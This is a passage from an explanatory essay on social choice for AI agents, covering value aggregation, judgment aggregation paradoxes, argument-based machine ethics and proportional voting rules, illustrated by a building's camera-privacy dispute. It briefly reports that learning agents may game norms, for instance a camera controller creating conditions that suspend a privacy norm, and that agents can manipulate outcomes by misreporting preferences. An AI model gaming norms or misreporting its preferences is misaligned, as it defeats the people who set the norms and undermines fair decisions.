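The mean and the median belong to a larger family of rules. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, applied this family to whole value systems, which include each agent's interpretation of its values as well as the weights. Two people may both value respect, for example, while one thinks that wearing black to a funeral shows it and the other thinks that wearing white does. The method merges the interpretations and the preferences separately, each time looking for the common judgement x that minimises its distance from the agents' judgements:

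[w₁|x₁ − x|ᵖ + w₂|x₂ − x|ᵖ + … + wₙ|xₙ − x|ᵖ]^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is agent i's judgement and wᵢ is its influence. The number p sets how heavily large disagreements count. With p = 1 and equal influence, the rule minimises total disagreement and gives the median, which is the utilitarian choice. With p = 2 it gives the mean. As p approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement matters and the result is the midpoint between the two most extreme agents. This is the egalitarian choice, since it is best for the worst-off agent. (Researchers have applied the same contrast to votes on connected yes-or-no questions.)

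Suppose that each of the six gives privacy a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8, and each of the four does the reverse:

| Rule | Common weight on privacy | Distance for each of the six | Distance for each of the four | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| p = 2 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.88 |
| p = ∞ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

Moving from the first rule to the last halves each privacy-first agent's distance, but it raises each safety-first agent's distance from 0 to 0.30 and increases total disagreement by a quarter.

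How many norms the four agents win depends on step two. If privacy has weight w, the privacy side of a norm wins when its gain in privacy divided by its loss in safety exceeds (1 − w)/w. The six agents favour privacy only when this ratio is above 4, while the four favour it whenever the ratio is above 1/4, so the two groups disagree on norms with ratios between 1/4 and 4. Suppose the ten norms have ratios of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3. A common weight of 0.2 gives the four no norms, 0.44 gives them three, and 0.5 gives them five. But if all ten norms have a ratio of 1, a weight of 0.44 still gives them none and 0.5 leaves all ten tied, so the common value system can move a long way towards the minority without changing any norm.

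The midpoint also does not depend on how many agents hold each view. One privacy-first agent facing nine safety-first agents would pull the common weight to 0.5, just as four do. If a single privacy-first agent exaggerated its weight, claiming 1 instead of 0.8, the midpoint would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, while the mean would rise by only 0.02 and the median would not change. In this example, the rules that move the common weight furthest toward the minority are also the easiest to manipulate by exaggerating.

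Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, tried the method on data from a consultation about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. The data covered 795 residents, five values and six policy options, and recorded whether each resident saw a given value as a reason for a given option. With p = 1, the common table of links between values and options was all zeros because no link had majority support. The most popular link, between leadership and having the municipality take charge, had 45 percent. Nearly every resident had given reasons, but all of these reasons were lost at this first step, even though no single group was persistently in the minority.

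The egalitarian rule did no better. At least one resident had affirmed each link and at least one had not, so the midpoint was always 0.5. A table of identical values, like a table of zeros, cannot be used to choose between policies. Only the mean distinguished common links from rare ones.

The residents' rankings of the five values showed a similar pattern. Going from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking of a value and the common ranking from three places to two, and raised the average gap by only 8 percent. This seems to benefit the outliers, but the egalitarian ranking (p = ∞) tied all five values and so gave no guidance about which should prevail.

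On a second dataset, the choice of p decided which value won. Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the value systems of 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey, and compared religiosity with permissiveness. With countries weighted by population, permissiveness won by 0.556 to 0.444 at p = 1 and narrowly at p = 2. Religiosity was ahead at p = 3 and led by 0.58 to 0.42 at p = ∞. At p = ∞, the result depends only on the extreme scores, including Georgia's 0.94 for religiosity, and not on population. Agents that could foresee such a result would disagree about p for the same reasons that they disagree about norms, and the method provides no neutral way to choose it.

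In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) studied what people regard as a fair compromise by asking participants to choose between health policies that affected three equal-sized groups. In one case, the first policy cut the cost of a medical visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the others, the second cut it by $1, $101 and $101, and the third by $51 for everyone. Adding up the savings favours the second policy. Multiplying them, a rule known as the Nash product, favours the third, because a very small saving for any group greatly reduces the product. When the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the policy with the highest Nash product. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that people also prefer the greatest total to the best result for the worst-off, so popular intuition seems to lie between the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes.

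In the building, if an agent's satisfaction is the number of norms it wins, the sum is greatest when the six agents win all ten norms. The product is greatest when the six win six norms and the other four agents win four norms. This is suggestive, but the participants were outsiders judging benefits of different sizes, and agents that stand to lose norms they now win might judge differently.

### Several agreements instead of one

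All of these rules produce a single value system for everyone. *Finding our common moral values* (2025) noted that researchers had proposed only one method for aggregating value systems. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) have since dropped the requirement of a single result, arguing that one consensus may represent nobody in a divided population.

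In their method, each agent starts with its own value system and a limit on how far it will move. It forms links with agents whose value systems are close enough for both sides' limits. In every round it moves part of the way towards its neighbours, while its original values pull it back, most strongly on the values it weights most heavily. Links break when agents drift too far apart, and new ones can form. The population eventually settles into groups, each with a shared value system. No central computer has to collect everyone's values. If the building's agents had limits too tight to bridge the gap between 0.2 and 0.8, they would split into a group of six and a group of four, and each group would keep its original values.

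They tested the method on the same two data sources. In the Dutch consultation, now with 876 residents, the loosest limits produced one group and the tightest produced 45, many of them containing a single person. They favoured an intermediate setting with eight groups, which cut the average distance between members' value weights from 0.25 to 0.08. One of these groups ranked becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first, and another ranked it last. The European data, with 36 countries, split into two groups under intermediate limits. One was mostly Eastern European, with Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mostly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness.

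Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measured each participant's utility by how close the group's value system was to the participant's own. In the Dutch data, the single utilitarian agreement had the widest spread of utilities and left some residents with very low ones. The single egalitarian agreement had a narrow spread on the links between values and options, but few residents had high utilities. With several agreements, more residents had high utilities, and the gains were clearest for value weights. In the European data, even two agreements reduced the spread considerably.

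Some of this improvement follows from the set-up. People in small, like-minded groups tend to be closer to their group's agreement, and if everyone formed a group of one, all the utilities would be perfect, so utility alone cannot show how many groups there should be. The measure also penalises squared distances, which the new method minimises within each group and the two older rules do not. Compared with a fairer baseline, the new method with a single group, the range of utilities for the links between values and options hardly changed, although more residents were near the top of it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) also keep several value systems, which they learn for a society of agents by clustering.

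Developers of language models face the same choice when they train on feedback from people who disagree. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring ones. If 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers to a contested question, that answer gets the higher score, and a model trained only to maximise the score will learn to give it every time. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey the alternatives. A developer can have the model present the range of views, adopt whichever perspective the user specifies, or give each answer as often as some population would. The last approach can still fail minorities. If two groups of equal size choose an answer 80 percent and 20 percent of the time, a model that swaps the two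 groups' rates still matches the overall figure of 50 percent. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and have not shown that it occurs in any particular model.

A chatbot can give different answers to different users. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues similarly suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if like-minded residents live near each other. The building could do the same with norms that apply to one tenant's rooms, such as whether the lights respond to a motion sensor. But the corridor cameras either record or do not, and whichever norm the agents adopt will bind all ten. Two separate agreements, one with a privacy weight of 0.2 and one with 0.8, would describe the disagreement accurately but would not settle whether the cameras record.

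## What if the norms chosen by majority contradict one another?

The building's ten norms have so far been independent, so any combination of results would be consistent. Real norms are often linked, and a decision on one can settle another. Separate majority votes on linked norms can produce a set that nobody could obey, even when every agent's own answers are consistent. The group then has to overrule at least one majority to remove the contradiction, and which agents lose depends on how it chooses the majority to overrule.

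### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, vote on three statements about the cameras. The building should make an announcement if and only if it records and the rule about announcing holds, because it has no other reason to make one.

| Agent | Record tonight | Whoever records must announce it | Announce tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | yes | yes |
| Y | yes | no | no |
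| Z | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The only consistent sets of answers are the three that the agents gave and no-no-no. The majority's answers are not among them. A building that adopted the majority's answers would record without announcing it, even though its rules would require whoever records to announce it.

The problem first came up in the study of courts with several judges. Such a court can vote on each legal issue and derive the verdict from the results, or vote on the verdict directly. Mongin (2018) points out in *Judgment Aggregation* that the two methods can give different verdicts when there are several judges, though never when there is only one, and that legal scholars have found no clear-cut way to choose between them. The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem to groups of any kind and named it the discursive dilemma.

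If the six safety-first agents among the ten all give the same consistent answers, those answers become the majority result, so the result can't contradict itself. A contradiction requires different majorities on different statements, as in the table, where each agent loses exactly one vote. Shifting majorities help minorities, as the earlier sections showed, but they can also lead a group to contradict itself.

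### List and Pettit's theorem

One might hope that some cleverer way of counting would avoid the contradiction. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that none does, if it has to meet some modest-looking conditions. Their theorem covers any agenda that contains two independent statements and a compound of them. Here the compound is "announce tonight", which amounts to "we record and the rule holds". No aggregation rule for such an agenda can satisfy all of these:

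- Universal domain and anonymity, as in May's theorem, with each agent now giving a consistent set of answers.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a statement depends only on the agents' answers to that statement, and in the same way for every statement and its negation.
- Collective rationality: the group answers every statement, its answers are consistent, and it accepts whatever follows from them.

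The table is enough to prove this for three agents. Every statement splits them two to one. By anonymity only the numbers matter, and by systematicity the group must treat all these splits alike, so it sides either with the two every time or with the one every time. Siding with the two gives yes-yes-no. Siding with the one gives no-no-yes, which has the building announce a recording that it isn't making. Both are inconsistent. (With ten agents, a single five-five split is enough, because the rule then has no grounds for answering either yes or no.)

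Majority vote is the only rule that meets May's conditions on a single question. No rule meets them all on linked questions, so a group has to give up at least one condition. It could drop anonymity and always follow one agent, which would at least be consistent.

A less drastic solution is to limit the combinations of opinions that the rule has to handle. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority votes don't contradict one another under a condition he calls unidimensional alignment. This means the agents can be lined up so that, on every statement, all those that answer yes stand on one side of all those that answer no. If the number of agents is odd, the middle agent is on the winning side of every vote, so the group's answers match that agent's and must be consistent. X, Y and Z cannot be lined up this way, because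 each of them loses a vote and so none can be the middle agent. Alignment doesn't protect minorities, however, since the building's two blocs meet the condition and the four privacy-first agents still lose every time.

Another way to avoid contradictions is to treat yes and no differently. If a statement passes only when every agent accepts it, all three statements in the table fail. This rule always gives consistent results on this agenda, because all the agents accept the compound exactly when they all accept both of its parts. However, any single agent can block any yes. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, worked out which agendas allow a group to decide each statement separately without giving individual agents vetoes or handing control to a fixed subgroup.

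### Which majority to overrule

Most practical fixes give up systematicity and let some answers depend on others. In the premise-based procedure, the agents vote on recording and on the rule, and the answer on announcing follows from the results. Both premises pass, so the building records and announces, although two of the three agents voted against announcing.

The conclusion-based procedure uses only the vote on announcing, which fails. The building can then record or keep the rule, but not both.

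A distance-based procedure finds the consistent set of answers closest to the agents' answers overall. The distance between two sets, known as the Hamming distance, is the number of statements on which they differ.

| Result | Which repair leads to it | Answers lost by X, Y and Z | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes-yes-yes | Premise-based | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| yes-no-no | Conclusion-based, if the building records | 2, 0, 2 | 4 |
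| no-yes-no | Conclusion-based, if it keeps the rule | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| no-no-no | Unanimity for every yes | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |

The first three results are the three agents' own answers. They tie, so the distance-based procedure needs a tie-breaker. Overruling any one of the three majorities would restore consistency, but each choice gives a different agent everything it voted for and goes against each of the others on two answers. An agent that knew the votes in advance could therefore recommend the procedure that produces its own answers.

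Measured by distance, Z does equally badly under yes-yes-yes and yes-no-no. But Z voted against announcing only because it voted against recording, and it accepts that whoever records must announce it. If the cameras run anyway, Z's own answers favour an announcement over secret recording. Counting mismatches misses this because it treats an answer that follows from other answers as a separate demand.

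I would therefore favour the premise-based procedure here. It settles the questions on which the agents have independent views and provides a reason for the building's announcement. But someone has to decide which statements are the premises, and in a larger set of linked norms that choice is often open to dispute.

### Majority and arbitration operators

Distance-based procedures for this problem come from belief merging, a branch of computer science that studies how to combine several sources of information into one consistent set of beliefs, subject to given constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes how researchers applied belief merging methods to the discursive dilemma. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez distinguished two families of merging operators that matter for minorities.

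A majority operator eventually produces a result that agrees with a given source if enough copies of that source join the group. The standard example minimises the total distance between the result and the sources. An arbitration operator is designed to avoid leaving any source badly dissatisfied. The standard example compares two results by their distance to the farthest source, then to the next farthest, and so on until the distances differ, and chooses the result with the smaller distance.

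The ten-agent building shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the privacy side wins k of the ten norms. Each of the six safety-first agents then loses k norms, and each of the four privacy-first agents loses 10 − k. The total is

6k + 4(10 − k) = 40 + 2k

A majority operator therefore picks k = 0, and the four lose all ten norms. An arbitration operator minimizes the worst-off agents' losses, which are the larger of k and 10 − k, so it picks k = 5. Total losses rise from 40 to 50, but no agent loses more than five norms. These losses are the same whichever five norms the privacy side wins, so 252 packages tie.

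If four more privacy-first agents joined, the majority operator would switch to k = 10. The arbitration operator would stay at 5 because, like the midpoint of value weights, it doesn't depend on how many agents are on each side.

### Egalitarian judgment aggregation

In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) asked what fairness should mean when the statements are linked. They proposed two axioms and gave an example of when each might be desirable. A student union buying paintings for its office should avoid a choice that a few members detest, even if most members love pop art. A kindergarten teacher buying toys may care more that no child is much happier than another, because envy will cause trouble.

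The maximin property fits the student union. It rules out a result if some other consistent result would leave every agent closer to its own answers than the worst-off agent is now. The equity property fits the kindergarten. It requires the largest gap between any two agents' distances to be as small as possible. If H(Jᵢ, J) is the distance between agent i's answers and the result J, the two corresponding rules are:

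- MaxHam: choose J to minimise the largest H(Jᵢ, J).
- MaxEq: choose J to minimise the largest difference between H(Jᵢ, J) and H(Jⱼ, J) over all pairs of agents.

In the building, both rules give five norms to each side. But Botan and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both the maximin and equity axioms in every case. Their example has six issues, which could be norms, and logical links between them allow only four packages. Two of these are the agents' own choices, with one agent wanting norms 1 and 2 and the other wanting norms 3 and 4. The remaining packages are norm 2 alone and all six norms. Norm 2 alone differs from the first agent's choice on one norm and from the second's on three, while adopting all six differs from each agent's choice on four. Maximin requires norm 2 alone, and equity requires all six, although both agents would be better off with norm 2 alone. That seems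 to me a good reason to prefer maximin for norms, unless unequal treatment itself makes the agents stop cooperating.

Both axioms are incompatible with the principle that the majority should be followed whenever its answers are consistent. They also leave some cases unsettled. For X, Y and Z, MaxHam produces the same three-way tie as before, and MaxEq produces a tie among all four consistent results.

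Under both axioms, an agent can also gain by lying about which norms it wants. Suppose four packages are available: no norms, the first two, the first three, or all six. If one agent wants none and the other wants the first three, both rules choose the first two as a compromise. If the second agent instead claims to want all six, the midpoint shifts and both rules choose the first three, which is what that agent wanted. Botan and colleagues use these four packages to prove that any rule satisfying either axiom can be manipulated this way.

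Under any rule that satisfies maximin, an agent can never gain by two cruder strategies, staying away from the vote or reporting the exact opposite of its answers. A rule that satisfies equity prevents neither. Suppose there are five norms and, as in the paper's counterexample, only five packages can be adopted: none of the norms, norms 3 and 4, norms 2 to 4, norm 1 alone, or all five. One agent wants none and the other wants 2 to 4. MaxEq adopts 3 and 4, which differs from what the first agent wants on two norms. If that agent claims to want all five, MaxEq adopts norm 1 alone, because this is equally far from both reports, and the result differs from what the agent actually wants on only one norm.

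The voting rules also differ in how much computation they need. Norm-by-norm voting needs one count per norm. Finding a result for MaxEq is about as hard as for MaxHam, and no known method is fast for either in the worst case. Even without logical links between norms, deciding whether some package is equally far from every agent is NP-hard. This hardly matters with ten norms, because a computer can try all 1,024 packages, but a hundred norms give about 10³⁰. For larger cases, Botan and colleagues suggest answer set programming, in which a programmer states the constraints and a solver searches for results that meet them. They leave open whether finding a lie that benefits an agent is equally hard, but in a building with ten norms, a program that knew the other agents' answers could try every possible report.

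### Settling conflicts by argument

All of these methods use the agents' answers and ignore their reasons. Some researchers in logic and machine ethics have tried to resolve conflicts by comparing the reasons instead. In *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), each stakeholder, such as a user, manufacturer or lawmaker, is represented inside the machine by an "avatar" that consists of the stakeholder's norms and the arguments those norms support. The paper explicitly rejects deciding what is moral by majority.

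In their example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, tell the adults, or tell both the adults and the police. Under the parents' norms, smoking is bad behaviour, and the home should tell them about it and then not call the police. Under the manufacturer's norms, the home should not report customers unless the law requires it. Under the law's norms, the smoking is illegal and the home should call the police. The teenager argues that if the smoking is for medical purposes, nobody may infer that it is illegal.

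The system represents these arguments as a network that shows which ones attack which. A set of arguments is acceptable if none of them attack each other and the set counters every attack from outside. A sensor reading shows that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the medical argument. Two acceptable sets remain, one for calling the police and one against. If each stakeholder had one vote, the family and the manufacturer would outvote the law two to one against calling. The system instead uses a given ranking of values that puts legality first and health last, so the home calls the police.

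The result still depends on how one compares sets of values. Liao and colleagues consider two methods. One favours the police because their side appeals to the highest-ranked value, legality. The other produces a tie because both sides also appeal to health, the lowest-ranked value.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the full version of the system, which uses a ranking only after two other steps have failed. The paper's running example is a smart speaker, made by a company registered in Norway, that picks up signs of a threat to many lives. Every pair of stakeholders is in conflict. Considered separately, the law's norms require the manufacturer to comply with the law, the user's require the speaker to protect privacy, and the manufacturer's require the speaker to collect data without permission. The user also has a norm in favour of reporting grave threats,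 but the user's privacy norm defeats it.

The first step is to pool all the arguments and work out which ones attack which. This can settle a conflict if one stakeholder's argument defeats one that another relied on. For the speaker, this step leaves two acceptable sets, one for collecting data and reporting the threat and the other for protecting privacy.

The second step merges the norms, so that a norm from one stakeholder can combine with a norm from another. Under the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway does business there. Under the law's, a company doing business there must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Together they yield an argument for compliance that can't be built from either stakeholder's norms alone. In this case the new argument makes matters worse, because there are now three acceptable sets. But if the law instead permitted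 such companies not to protect users' privacy, the same step would resolve the conflict, and the speaker would comply with the law and report the threat.

Only the third step ranks the stakeholders, using norms that depend on the situation. If a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If there is a critical danger, the law also outranks the user; otherwise, the user outranks the law. These rankings cancel or reverse attacks in the network. For the speaker, one acceptable set remains: comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat. This set excludes the user's privacy norm. Liao and colleagues prevent a stakeholder from activating a ranking in its own favour merely by asserting an opinion, but they take the ranking norms as given. If the ranking still leaves several options, one possibility is to let the machine choose freely.

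Argument protects a minority better than counting votes does when the minority has a relevant fact or an exception. If the smoking had been medical, the teenager's argument would have defeated the case for calling the police, however many stakeholders supported it. Repeating an argument doesn't strengthen it, because a counterargument that defeats one copy defeats them all. The losing side also gets an explanation it can contest. For example, the speaker's user could dispute whether there was a critical danger.

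These advantages depend on stakeholders writing the right norms in advance, and the system cannot apply an exception that nobody anticipated. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that such systems often struggle in large environments where the consequences of an action are uncertain. His alternative uses argument-based advisors to supervise agents that learn by trial and error. These agents may learn to game the norms, which he calls norm avoidance. For instance, a camera controller might learn to create the circumstances that suspend a privacy norm.

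The building's original conflict over the cameras is harder to resolve because neither side has the facts wrong. Pooling their arguments leaves two acceptable sets, and merging their norms adds nothing that would defeat either. The outcome therefore depends on the ranking, much as it did with the priority rules from law. Being outnumbered no longer counts against the four at that point, but they depend entirely on whoever writes the ranking. A ranking that varies with the situation would help them. If safety came first only during a specific threat, the cameras would stay off on most nights. But the six have no reason to agree to that if they can also outvote the four on the ranking.

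## Which voting rules give a minority its share of the decisions?

Averaging the agents' values gave the four privacy-first agents some norms but didn't guarantee them a particular number, and arbitration would give them five norms whether they were four agents or one. Proportionality is more exact because it requires a group's share of the decisions to match its share of the voters, so four agents out of ten should get their way on four norms out of ten.

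*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) gives the example of five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. A majority vote would always send them to a French restaurant, although it would be fairer to eat Indian food two weeks in five. The group can't split a single dinner this way, so a proportional rule has to consider a series of decisions together.

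### Buying decisions with equal budgets

The method of equal shares gives every agent one unit of voting money. If n agents make T decisions, each decision costs n/T, so the agents' money exactly covers all the decisions. The supporters of the winning side pay, dividing the price as evenly as their remaining budgets allow. On each norm, the method chooses the side that can raise the price with the smallest payment per supporter.

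With ten agents and ten norms, each decision costs one unit. On the cameras, the six supporters of recording would pay 1/6 each, less than the 1/4 each for the four opponents, so the cameras record. The same happens on the next five norms, and then the six have no money left. The four still have one unit each, so they buy the last four norms at 1/4 each, which leaves six norms decided for safety and four for privacy.

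The result changes if the blocs overlap. Suppose two of the six side with privacy on three of the norms:

| Rule | Norms won by the four privacy-first agents | Norms won by the four firm safety-first agents | Norms won by the two in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Equal shares, the three norms come first | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Equal shares, the three norms come last | 4 | 6 | 9 |

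When the three norms come first, six supporters split the price, so the four spend only half their money on them and have enough left to buy two more. When the three norms come last, the two in between have already spent everything on safety norms, so the four have to pay for the three alone.

Whoever writes the agenda therefore has some power over the result. Even when each bloc always votes together, the method of equal shares lets the bloc of six decide the first six norms and leaves the bloc of four the last ones, which might be the least important.

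*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) compares equal shares with two older rules. One of them, sequential Phragmén, adapts Phragmén's 1894 method for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Each decision places a load of one unit, shared among its supporters, and the rule chooses the side that keeps the heaviest load on any voter as low as possible. In the building, a safety win on the cameras puts a load of 1/6 on each of its six supporters. Another safety win would raise that to 2/6, while a privacy win would put only 1/4 on each of its four supporters, so privacy wins the second norm. Safety leads by three wins to two after five norms and by six to four after ten.

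Proportional approval voting (PAV) decides all the votes together. An agent's first win counts for 1, its second for 1/2, its third for 1/3 and so on, and PAV chooses the package with the highest total. When the group of six wins six norms and the group of four wins four, giving the six another norm would add 6 × 1/7 and subtract 4 × 1/4, while giving the four another would add 4 × 1/5 and subtract 6 × 1/6. Either change would lower the total. But PAV fixes only how many norms each group wins, so all 210 ways of choosing the four privacy norms tie.

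### What a group is owed

These rules produce the same split for two rigid blocs, but they differ when groups agree only some of the time. Researchers compare them by a set of guarantees called justified representation. A group agrees on a decision if all its members support the same option. If a group S agrees on k decisions, it is owed ℓ of the decisions when

|S| ≥ ℓ × n/k

The four privacy-first agents agree on all ten norms, so they are owed four. If they agreed on only five, they would be owed two.

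A group's claim to ℓ decisions can be interpreted in two ways. Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires that at least ℓ decisions have outcomes supported by some member of the group, possibly a different member each time. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that at least one member support the outcomes of at least ℓ decisions. The difference matters when voters can support several options. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, four voters make eight decisions. One voter always supports options a and b, and another always supports a and c, so together they are owed four decisions. If b wins twice and c wins twice, the result satisfies PJR but not EJR, because each of the two voters supports only two of the outcomes.

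Both guarantees also have weak versions, which protect only groups that agree on every decision. Chandak and colleagues established which rules meet which guarantee:

| Rule | What it needs to know in advance | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Equal shares | The number of decisions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PAV | Every vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

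Equal shares can fail a group that cares only about early decisions. In one example, three agents vote on six norms, so each norm costs half a unit. Two agents always vote together, and the third opposes them on the first three norms and supports nothing after that. The pair can buy each norm for 1/4 apiece, while the third agent would have to pay 1/2, so the pair wins all three. When the pair runs out of money, the third agent still has its full budget but supports none of the remaining norms, so it never gets the one decision it was owed.

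PAV meets every guarantee, but finding its best package is NP-hard. A faster version starts from any package and changes one decision at a time as long as the score rises enough, and still meets all four guarantees. PAV also requires every vote in advance, which is harder to avoid. Chandak and colleagues report a proof that no rule can satisfy EJR if it has to settle each decision before the later votes are known. The ten building norms could all go on one ballot, but agents that meet new conflicts every week would need a rule like Phragmén's.

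Even EJR guarantees wins to only one member of a group. Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, showed that some stronger guarantees can also always be met. One of them, full justified representation, is based on what every member could get if the group controlled a number of decisions proportional to its size. The known method for achieving it involved a slow search through groups and possible decisions. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) introduced a still stronger guarantee that a computer can achieve and check efficiently. Checking matters if agents are to trust a result. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, found that the earlier guarantees are harder to check for a series of decisions than for an elected committee.

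### The Moral Machine experiment

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine data, the choices about self-driving cars that Noothigattu and colleagues had averaged into one model. Each respondent had made only 13 comparisons, too few for an accurate personal model, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries and treated each country as a voter. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 responses from each country.

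The countries then made 100 decisions. Each decision had 100 alternatives, and each country's model voted for the one it ranked highest. The alternatives came from the 500 that the models disagreed about most in a pool of 240,000.

Approval voting, which picks the alternative with the most votes, made the same choice as the combined model in 84 percent of rounds. Both agreed less often with the experiment's five proportional rules (Phragmén's, equal shares, PAV and two of Lackner's). All five spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries and left the country at the 25th percentile better off. The combined model mostly reproduced the most popular view rather than blending the countries' views in proportion, even though it was trained on equal samples from every country. This is in line with the criticism of averaging by Feffer and colleagues.

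The test deliberately used contested choices. The country models mostly agreed on randomly drawn alternatives, so a proportional rule had less to correct there. Each country had one vote regardless of its population, so minorities within a country had no separate influence.

Proportional rules need not lower average satisfaction much. Chandak and colleagues also ran the rules on ballots from general elections in California and Colorado, where voters had decided dozens of contests at once. PAV distributed wins more equally than the method the elections used, and the difference in average satisfaction was almost negligible. Real voters' opinions overlap more than those of the building's two blocs, which makes it easier to find combinations of outcomes that help voters who often lose without hurting many others.

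### Giving more weight to earlier losers

Lackner's perpetual voting rules use past results to weight the next vote. Under one of these rules, Perpetual PAV, each agent has a weight of 1/(w + 1), where w is the number of votes it has won so far. On the first norm, the six agents in the majority have a combined weight of 6 and the four in the minority have 4, so the majority wins. Each majority agent's weight then falls to 1/2, which reduces their total to 3, and the minority wins the second norm. Over ten norms, the majority again wins six and the minority wins four.

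A rule that adds weight for losses, rather than removing it for wins, can shut out small groups. Suppose every decision has three options, and six agents always back one, three another, and one agent the last. If each loss adds one unit to an agent's weight, a loss adds six units to the largest group's total, three to the middle group's and only one to the lone agent's. The lone agent's total never catches up, so it never wins, however long the series lasts. Under Perpetual PAV, which removes weight for wins, the lone agent keeps a weight of 1 while the others' totals fall, and it wins one decision in ten. Lackner and Maly (2021) prove in *Perpetual Voting* that no rule whose weights depend only on the number of losses can be proportional in general.

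Lackner also wanted to limit dry spells, meaning runs of decisions in which an agent never wins. Any rule that counts only wins, or only losses, allows dry spells of any length, because an agent that won often in the past may have to wait while the others catch up. Perpetual Reset adds 1 to an agent's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. With n agents, every dry spell is shorter than 2n − 2 decisions. For ten agents that still allows seventeen losses in a row, so the limit offers no protection in a series of ten norms, and the rule isn't proportional either.

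Of the eight rules Lackner examined, only Perpetual Consensus gives each group its proportional share of decisions when votes stay the same, limits how long an agent can go without winning, and is unaffected by decisions on which everybody agrees. Under this rule, every agent gains one unit of weight per decision, and the winners together lose as many units as there are agents. In the building, safety wins the first, third and fifth norms, privacy wins the second and fourth, and the weights then return to their starting values.

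Ignoring unanimous decisions may sound like a technicality, but it can determine whether the minority gets anything. Suppose the ten agents agree on five norms and split six to four on the other five. The four then win the following numbers of contested norms:

| Rule | Agreed norms first | Contested norms first |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 2 | 0 |
| PAV | 1 | 1 |
| Perpetual PAV | 1 | 2 |
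| Sequential Phragmén | 2 | 2 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 2 | 2 |

When the contested norms come first, equal shares lets the six buy all five of them. The four then pay for most of the norms that everybody wanted. This result satisfies even EJR, as does the result of majority voting, because the four are owed only four of the ten decisions and already get five from the agreed norms.

A majority that controlled the agenda could therefore fill it with uncontroversial norms and claim to have given the minority its share. The minority's proportional share of the contested norms is two out of five, and only Phragmén's rule and Perpetual Consensus give it that share in both orders. This is a good reason to choose one of them over equal shares for the building.

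### Storable votes

All of these rules treat every decision as equally important. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, studied a rule that lets voters show what matters most to them. Their opening example, adapted to the building, has three norms with different stakes:

| Norm | Value of winning to each of the six | Value of winning to each of the four |
|---|---|---|
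| Cameras | 3 | 1 |
| Door locks | 2 | 2 |
| Lifts | 1 | 3 |

If the six win on all three norms, the total benefit is 6 × 6 = 36. If the four win on the lifts, the six lose 6 units and the four gain 12, so the total rises to 42.

With storable votes, each voter has one regular vote on every decision and an equal stock of bonus votes to cast when it chooses. The four could save their bonus votes for the lifts. The six could still outvote them there, but only by using bonus votes they would rather use on the cameras.

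Even with storable votes, a minority can be too small to win any decisions. Casella and colleagues tested a case in the laboratory with two decisions and two bonus votes per voter. In that case, a minority of m voters can cast at most 3m votes on one decision. A majority of M voters that coordinates perfectly can cast 2M votes on each, so it always wins when 2M is greater than 3m. With six voters against four, both totals are 12, and the four win a quarter of the decisions in the equilibrium that Casella and colleagues analyse. Three voters against a coordinated seven would win nothing. If the majority's members have different priorities and can't coordinate, the majority is certain of winning only when it is more than three times as large as the minority. Programs that share a design or exchange messages can coordinate easily, which makes storable votes less useful to small minorities of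 agents.

The experiments used students at three American universities, mostly in committees of three against two. A computer drew the value of each decision at random, and the students earned money for the decisions they won. Under ordinary majority voting, the minority would have won nothing. With storable votes, the two-person minority won 22 to 26 percent of decisions when all members of a group had the same priorities, and about 15 percent when each member's priorities were separate, both much less than its 40 percent share of the committee. In the one session with five against four, the minority won about 23 percent.

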